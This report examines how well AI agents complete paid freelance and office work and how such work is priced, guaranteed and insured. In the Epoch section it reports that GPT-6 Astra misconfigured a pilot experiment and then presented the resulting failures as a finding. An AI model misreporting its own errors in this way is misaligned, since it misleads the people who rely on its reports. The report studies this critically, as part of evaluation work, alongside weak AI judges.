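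Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and the freelancer's finished work. The AI agent gets only the brief and the files. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a delivery could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to an overall judgment, decided by a majority of two or three judges.

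The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of their reliability, because two people who each rejected 97 percent of deliveries at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. Better evidence comes from the researchers, who rechecked every delivery that the judges had accepted and, in 50 randomly chosen projects, found no good work that the judges had rejected.

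### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

In October 2025 the best AI agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported pass rates of 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.

The first published figure for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 of the projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the judges could see the rest. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, still well above the others.

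Fable 5 also led the July leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the July scores probably understate what current AI agents can do.

Better models account for only part of the rise. In the original trial, most AI agents had about an hour and a budget of up to $30 per project. By July they had up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The researchers had also added a second AI agent that criticized each delivery until it approved the work or the money ran out. A client who gives an AI agent one quick attempt will probably get worse results than these.

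### Obvious faults and hidden ones

Many of the early failures were easy to see. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' comments from roughly 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6 percent of deliveries, missing parts in 35.7 percent, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent and inconsistencies between files in 14.8 percent. Some deliveries had several faults. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and a house looked different from one picture to the next.

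Judging the work cost more than producing it. The computing for a delivery cost $2.34 on average, while one judgment took 11.4 minutes. If a judge earns $60 an hour, that judgment costs $11.40, almost five times as much as the computing. Two or three judgments per delivery take 23 to 34 minutes in total.

A real client might need longer than the judges did to check an AI agent's work, because the client has no finished professional version to compare it with. The judges could also stop as soon as they found a fault that made the work unusable. Mazeika and colleagues expect judging to take longer as the work improves, since glaring errors will become rarer.

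GPT-5.5's work on one architecture project was harder to judge than a short video. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed this.

The Center for AI Safety tried to save money by building an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate for four earlier AI systems, then used it on two newer models.

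| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the AI judge recognized every good delivery, the human judges would have found about 65 percent of the work it accepted from GPT-5.5 unacceptable, and about 56 percent of the work it accepted from Opus 4.8. The AI judge ranked the models correctly, so it could help a client choose an AI agent, but not decide which deliveries to pay for. The Center for AI Safety attributes the AI judge's failure to weak skills with professional software, a weakness the AI agents doing the projects share. Catalini and colleagues warned of this kind of shared blind spot.

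### What a complete brief leaves out

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) of Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, review this benchmark and two others. They expect agents that score higher to be more useful in practice. But all three give the agent one set of instructions and grade one set of results, whereas human workers often discuss what the client wants, ask about details and revise their work after feedback.

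The Remote Labor Index goes further and tells AI agents not to ask questions. This makes the work harder because an agent can't clear up doubts, but the briefs make it easier. The freelancer who had finished the job supplied the brief, and reviewers asked for anything that was missing. Working out what a job required was one of the largest extra costs at the German bank, and here people had already done it before the agent started.

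The benchmark also leaves out work that requires a team, contact with the client or a long wait before anyone can assess it. The judges see each delivery once and don't have to use it afterwards, so the automation rate measures only acceptance at delivery and leaves out the cost of maintaining the work. A floor plan may pass even if the architect can't easily edit it later, and a fault like the shop's wrong refunds could escape notice.

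The projects aren't a balanced sample of office work either. The researchers needed work that judges could inspect in a web browser, so the index contains a lot of design and video. GDPval, a benchmark by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, consists mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat the human expert on 74 percent of GDPval tasks, according to Brand and Burnham, while the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4 percent. A client needs to know which kind of task its own work resembles before applying either figure to it.

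### Work that depends on house standards

Epoch AI has also tried giving AI models some of its own work, which depends more on what its employees already know. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the models regular tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards used for employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

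Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but it produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the report might have believed it, because finding the mistake required checking the experiment's setup.

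Meeting 65 percent of the requirements may save less than 65 percent of the work, because an employee may have to repeat the analysis if the remaining 35 percent includes a wrong conclusion. But the score also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can already do makes the score a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can take over.

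*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two in its title. None met Epoch's standard for employees. The tasks and standards are one organization's, but the result suggests that the client's unwritten knowledge still matters with models much newer than those in the original Remote Labor Index.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

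Acceptance rates don't measure the time people spend instructing AI and correcting its work. The best-known measurements of that time come from two trials described by METR (2026). In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years (study summary reproduced in Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

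Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent. The measured time covered the whole task, including writing instructions for the AI and checking and repairing its output. In screen recordings, the programmers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up that output.

The programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had actually slowed them down. A task that took an hour without AI would have taken 71 minutes with it, but the programmer would have believed it took 48. A client that asks its staff how much time AI saves them could easily be misled in the same way, so surveys are a poor substitute for timing the work.

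The 19 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest. The models are almost two years old, and the programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for the AI to add. They also worked alongside an AI tool, whereas a client who delegates a whole job to an AI agent can do something else while the agent works.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but it considers the results unreliable. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time for programmers from the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown.

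The main difficulty was that more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also said they had held back some tasks for this reason. Suppose a programmer expects AI to cut one task from ten hours to two and another from two hours to one and a half. If she keeps the first task out of the trial, the researchers see a time saving of 25 percent instead of about 71 percent, so the true speedup was probably larger than the estimates. The researchers also struggled to measure the time of programmers who ran several AI agents at once, which is increasingly common.

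Evidence about repairs inside companies is much weaker. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a *Guardian* report that job listings for cleaning up AI work had risen by 87 percent. Freelancers said clients offered too little for this work. The rise shows that some clients pay for repairs, but not that repairs are becoming more common per job. If the amount of AI work doubled while cleanup listings rose by 87 percent, listings per piece of AI work would fall slightly.

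### Offshoring's extra costs, revisited

The German bank had extra costs for specification and design, knowledge transfer, control, and coordination. None of these trials recorded all four, so the comparison below combines their results with what we know about how clients use AI agents.

| Extra cost | What has shrunk | What remains or is new |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | Drafting documents | Deciding what the client wants |
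| Knowledge transfer | Retraining after staff leave | Explaining unwritten rules and standards |
| Control | Catching broken or missing files, as models improve | Finding plausible errors in a larger volume of work |
| Coordination | Travel, time zones and choosing team members | Dividing up the work and deciding which deliveries to review |

The savings on coordination and staff turnover follow from how AI agents work. The researchers did not measure these savings, and the Remote Labor Index excluded projects that required a team or contact with the client.

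Agents still need unwritten knowledge. The cluttered chart shows that even a large set of examples may not convey a standard that employees apply without thinking. The bank's contractors had the same trouble with its business rules.

The cost of checking may even rise, because AI agents produce so much work. A judge who needs 11.4 minutes per delivery can assess about 42 in an eight-hour day. The freelancers took an average of 28.9 hours per project, so it would take about 150 of them working full time to keep one judge busy. If an AI agent finished a project in an hour, five or six copies running for the same eight hours would be enough. The client must then hire more judges, check fewer deliveries or order less work.

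The remaining errors may also take longer to find if AI developers remove the obvious ones first. A client can quickly reject a corrupted file, but GPT-5.5's bathroom picture and GPT-6 Astra's false finding looked like competent work. The total cost of control could still fall if errors become rare enough that the client can safely check only a sample.

### When a first attempt by AI pays

A client has to pay for an agent's failed attempts and for finding out which ones failed, so an automation rate of 15.8 percent doesn't mean that the client saves 15.8 percent of its spending.

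Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job, the median price in the index. The client first lets an AI agent try the job for $20, and an employee who costs $60 an hour checks the result. If the work isn't acceptable, the client hires the freelancer. For simplicity, assume the employee never makes a mistake and the freelancer can use the same brief.

| Chance that the AI's work is acceptable | Average saving on the freelancer | Net gain if a check takes 11.4 minutes | Net gain if a check takes an hour |
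|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5.00 | −$26.40 | −$75.00 |
| 15.8% | $31.60 | $0.20 | −$48.40 |
| 60% | $120.00 | $88.60 | $40.00 |

At the rate Fable 5 achieved, the client barely breaks even with a quick check and loses money with a thorough one. The result also depends on the agent's price. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and if an attempt cost $50, the client would lose about $30 per job even with the quick check.

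The automation rate can also overstate the savings because it counts cheap and expensive projects equally. Manus succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in the original trial, but those projects were worth only $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total value.

Ordering more attempts won't necessarily help. If Fable 5 had a 15.8 percent chance of success on each attempt, whatever the project, a client could expect an acceptable result after about six attempts. But it may succeed almost every time on some projects and never on others. Six attempts at a project it can't do would only give the client six failed deliveries to check.

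A client can do much better by choosing suitable jobs, as the last row of the table shows. The type of work is a better guide than the length of the job. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, while the successes in the original trial were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. A client could start with a few jobs of each type and continue only with the types that usually pass.

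To find out if delegation is worthwhile, the client would have to record more than whether it accepted the work. It could assign similar jobs at random to an AI agent or a contractor, then log the hours its own staff spend specifying, explaining, checking and repairing each one. It would also have to keep counting repairs for some months after delivery, since some faults appear late.

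## How AI work is priced, guaranteed and insured

Even a client with good records of an AI agent's failures has to buy on terms a provider will accept. These terms differ mainly in what the client pays for. AI developers commonly charge by the token, so the client also pays for failed attempts. Business software companies have traditionally charged for each employee who uses a program ("per seat"), but some now charge for each action an AI agent takes or each result it delivers.

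Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management software, charges in all of these ways except by the token. Its *Agentforce Pricing* gives list prices for its AI agents, and its *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) shows how many prepaid credits each use consumes.

| What the client pays for | List price |
|---|---|
| An employee's unlimited use | $125 a month |
| One action, such as looking up an order | $0.10 |
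| One conversation with a customer | $2 |
| One resolved case | $2 |

In Salesforce's own example, telling a customer where her order is takes two actions, which cost $0.20. A client that pays per resolved case pays $2 for the same answer. Salesforce reports that its AI agents resolved 70 percent of inquiries on its own help site. At that rate, 100 order inquiries would cost $20 if billed per action and $140 if billed per resolved case. Paying per resolved case would be cheaper only if inquiries took more than 14 actions on average. The price per resolved case also covers some data charges that the price per action does not, but for simple questions the client pays a lot to avoid being billed for failures.

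### What counts as a resolved case

Payment by result is most developed in customer service. Three companies charge a fixed amount when their AI agent resolves a case, but they define "resolved" differently. The table uses the published rules for Intercom's Fin and for Zendesk. For Salesforce, it uses the account an executive gave to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*.

| | Fin | Salesforce | Zendesk |
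|---|---|---|---|
| Price per resolved case | $0.99 | $2 | $1.50 in one listing |
| The customer stops replying | Resolved after 24 hours | Resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes by voice | An AI model judges the conversation after 72 hours |
| The customer asks for a person | No charge | No charge, unless her last feedback is positive | No charge |
| The customer comes back later | Charge removed if she returns to the same conversation | No deduction mentioned | The 72 hours must pass without a follow-up |

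Zendesk's price comes from a listing on the online marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Zendesk itself tells buyers to ask its sales staff. Sierra, another provider, publishes no prices. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* says the company agrees with each client on what counts as a result and usually charges nothing if a person has to take over. For simple jobs, such as directing customers to the right department, it suggests charging per conversation.

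Fin also charges for some cases that a person finishes. If the client has written a procedure that ends by handing the customer to an employee, Fin bills $0.99 when its AI agent completes the procedure. If the client puts the instruction to hand over in its general rules instead, the handover is free.

### Customers who give up

Salesforce promised when it launched the product not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". But under the rules that Martin reports, a case counts as resolved if the customer exchanges a few messages and then closes the page without comment. The executive explained that Salesforce can't see why the customer left or what she does next. Fin acknowledges that it bills for frustrated customers who leave, unless its system detects the frustration and passes them to a person.

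Suppose 1,000 customers contact the online shop. The AI agent solves 500 problems, 300 customers ask for a person, and 200 give up without saying so. Fin would bill the shop for 700 cases, counting the 500 solved problems and the 200 customers who gave up. The bill would be $693, or $1.39 for each solved problem. At Salesforce's price, the shop would pay $2.80 per solved problem.

This payment rule invites multitask distortion because it rewards the provider when a customer stops asking for help, whether or not the customer got any. If the provider made it harder to reach a person and half of the 300 gave up, Fin's bill would rise by $148.50 even though no more problems had been solved. There is no public evidence that either company does this. Clients can write their own rules for when to hand customers over to a person, and a provider that annoys a client's customers may lose the client.

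Fin's rules also create a less obvious incentive to guess rather than ask for clarification. If its AI agent answers a question and the customer goes silent, Fin earns $0.99. If the agent asks her to clarify the question and she goes silent, Fin earns nothing. Yet one of the German bank's main complaints about its contractors was that they left questions unasked.

The incentive to misclassify buyers is larger in sales work. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists a charge of $9.99 when Fin classifies a potential buyer as meeting the client's criteria and $0.99 when it doesn't, so Intercom earns $9 more if Fin lets a doubtful case through. The client's salespeople will probably notice if too many of these leads are useless, which makes this distortion easier to detect than one that depends on a customer's silence.

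A customer can also be satisfied with bad work. If Fin promises someone a larger refund than the shop owes her, she will probably thank it, and her thanks count as confirmation that it resolved the case. The shop then pays $0.99 for a mistake that costs it much more. The customer can easily judge whether she got what she wanted, but the shop also needs to know whether she was entitled to it.

### Letting the provider's AI decide

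Zendesk tries to avoid charging for conversations that customers abandon. Under rules it introduced in May 2026, an AI model reviews each conversation after three days of inactivity, and Zendesk charges only if the model finds that the AI agent satisfied the request. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar use of AI to decide which cases to count.

This is better than treating all silence as success, but the provider that collects the money also runs the judge. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest when the plants they inspected paid them. An AI judge doesn't depend on fees as those auditors did, but the provider chooses how strict it is. The judge also has access only to the text of the conversation, so it can't tell whether a promised refund arrived.

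Zendesk shows clients how it classified each conversation and why, so they can check a sample. Reading 50 transcripts at three minutes each would take an employee two and a half hours, which could be worthwhile. In a 2024 discussion under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one client complained that Zendesk had counted about 1,300 resolutions in a month, many of them false, when her plan included 210. That was before the current rules, and one complaint doesn't show how common such errors are.

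### Outsourcing firms stop selling hours

Outsourcing firms paid by the hour earn less when AI shortens the work. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts as clients demand more* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, Reuters, 2026) reports that fees increasingly depend on results. The chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services says that about 80 percent of its contracts for finance, human resources and other business services tie fees to results.

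Software contracts have changed much less. Business Standard's *As AI changes pricing, IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals* (2026) reports that Indian IT firms still earn almost all their revenue from time-and-materials and fixed-price contracts. Results-based contracts bring in only 6 to 7 percent of revenue at Coforge, a mid-sized firm. At Cognizant, they make up 45 percent of new contracts for running clients' business processes. These shares are hard to compare, partly because Business Standard's definition of results-based contracts also includes payment for usage.

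Accenture (2026) also told investors on a call that it was shifting some areas toward "non-FTE" models, which don't charge by the number of full-time staff. IT clients are reopening contracts before they expire because AI has reduced the time and staff needed, according to *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

People familiar with the new contract terms told Reuters that Cognizant and the truck maker Daimler Truck will split the savings from AI, and that the German utility E.ON will pay HCLTech nothing for the first year of a cloud management contract. From the second year, HCLTech's pay depends on efficiency gains and other business results. HCLTech may expect to recover the cost of that first year later.

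A contractor may also accept such terms because it is too optimistic. The head of Tech Mahindra, another outsourcing firm, told analysts that some rivals assume productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years. Suppose a job costs a contractor $100 today, and it agrees to do the job for $40 because it expects AI to cut the cost to $30. If AI cuts the cost only to $50, the contractor loses $10 on every job and has a strong reason to skip checks that the client can't see. Infosys says it has walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense.

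Splitting the savings is also difficult because the two sides must agree on what the work would have cost without AI. Payment based on a client's sales has a similar problem. The payments company Stripe warns that higher sales may come from marketing, product changes or the season, according to Dong (董) in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Dong also reports that OpenAI has begun letting some large clients pay only when its AI completes a task.

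### A guarantee measured in engineers' hours

Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, charges for usage but guarantees a minimum value. According to Wu (2026), in *AI should earn its keep*, an AI estimator reviews each job Devin finishes, assesses whether the output was useful, and estimates how long a human engineer would have needed. Code that the client doesn't adopt adds no hours. Near the end of the client's annual contract, Cognition converts the total hours into dollars at a standard rate. If that amount is less than the client's usage cost, Cognition makes up the difference in usage credits, up to $10 million. Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee* limits the offer to qualifying large customers.

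Counting only adopted code is a sensible safeguard, since somebody at the client has judged the code good enough to use. The estimate of hours is less reliable. Cognition compared it with estimates by its clients' engineers, and Wu argues that errors in both directions average out, but this is true only if people are as likely to guess too low as too high. In METR's first trial, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

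Suppose a client spends $1 million on Devin and the standard rate is $80 an hour, so Devin must replace 12,500 hours of work to meet the guarantee. If it actually replaces 10,000, Cognition should owe $200,000 in credits. But if the estimator overstates the hours by 30 percent, it reports 13,000 and Cognition owes nothing. The client's engineers may also have spent 4,000 hours explaining tasks to Devin and reviewing its code, and the guarantee doesn't subtract these hours from the work Devin replaces. Wu acknowledges that clients still need to measure the return on their spending.

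### Who pays for a fault found late

The shop's refund fault was discovered after a month. By then, the time limits set by Salesforce (two hours), Fin (24 hours) and Zendesk (72 hours) would all have passed. Fin also promises to remove a charge, with no time limit, if the customer returns to the same conversation, but the shop would get back only the $0.99. Under Cognition's guarantee, faulty code would count as useful work once the shop had adopted it, and the published description offers no compensation for losses the code causes.

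The published rules for resolved cases can reduce the provider's fee to zero, but they don't make the provider pay for damage. In the earlier example of a large and a small model, the client did best with a contract that made the provider pay for each failure. Without such a term, the client bears most of the loss from a late fault unless the law gives it a claim. Under the AWS listing for Zendesk, fees are non-refundable except where the law requires a refund.

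Large clients may get better terms. Adam Mansfield of UpperEdge, a firm that helps clients negotiate with software companies, treats Salesforce's price and its minimum purchase of 1,000 resolutions as starting points for negotiation. He advises clients to write the definition of a resolution, the right to check bills and a way of settling disputes into the order. The advice is sound, though his firm sells this kind of help. Companies rarely publish negotiated contracts, so some with stronger protection may well exist without the public knowing. Companies also settle many disputes privately, so the small number of public disputes doesn't show that clients are satisfied.

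A client could also try to insure itself against an AI agent's mistakes, but the insurer would face the usual problems of hidden information: businesses with the most error-prone agents would be the keenest to buy, and insured clients would have less reason to check the work. A deductible, which leaves part of each loss with the client, would give the client some reason to keep checking. The insurer could also require tests, but the provider may replace the tested model before the policy ends.

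AI agents also create a less familiar problem for insurers, because one fault in a shared system can cause losses for many clients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $50,000 in a year. If their losses are independent, about ten businesses claim in a typical year, for a total of $500,000. If all the losses come from a faulty update to one shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 million in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer must be able to survive the $50 million year. It can charge much more, cap its payments or exclude AI errors from the policy. Caps and exclusions return some or all of the risk to the client.

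Professional liability insurance commonly covers only claims made while the policy is in force. A client that relies on its contractor's insurance may therefore have no cover if the contractor lets the policy lapse before anyone discovers the fault.

### Do prices follow the cost of measurement?

Barzel's theory suggests that clients will pay for results where users can measure them easily, and for inputs such as time or computation where they can't. Much of current practice fits this theory. Payment by result is common in customer service and routine business services, where the parties can count cases, but rare in software, where faults take longer to find. Fin's refunds also fit his prediction that sellers offer warranties when they can easily confirm a complaint. Fin can detect when a customer returns to the same conversation, but not when a customer phones the shop instead.

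Barzel's examples don't fit AI customer service exactly. In them, the user who measures the good is usually the buyer, whereas in customer service the shop pays and its customer judges. Fin and Salesforce also charge when a customer doesn't reply, though nobody has measured whether that customer was satisfied. This makes results easy to count but measures them poorly.

Bargaining power explains some of the other exceptions. E.ON and Daimler Truck want to pay for savings that are hard to measure, but their contractors accepted these terms in a market for service providers that the head of the research firm Everest Group described to Reuters as desperate. Such contracts may become rarer if demand for outsourcing recovers, even if the savings get no harder to measure.

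Clients also want predictable bills, and may care more about that than about paying only for success. Keenan (2026) reports in *Agentforce Help Agent* that Salesforce will let some clients pay per login or per registered member instead, with unlimited resolutions. A provider paid this way gains nothing by counting an abandoned conversation as a success. But as with any subscription, it can profit more by spending less on each answer.
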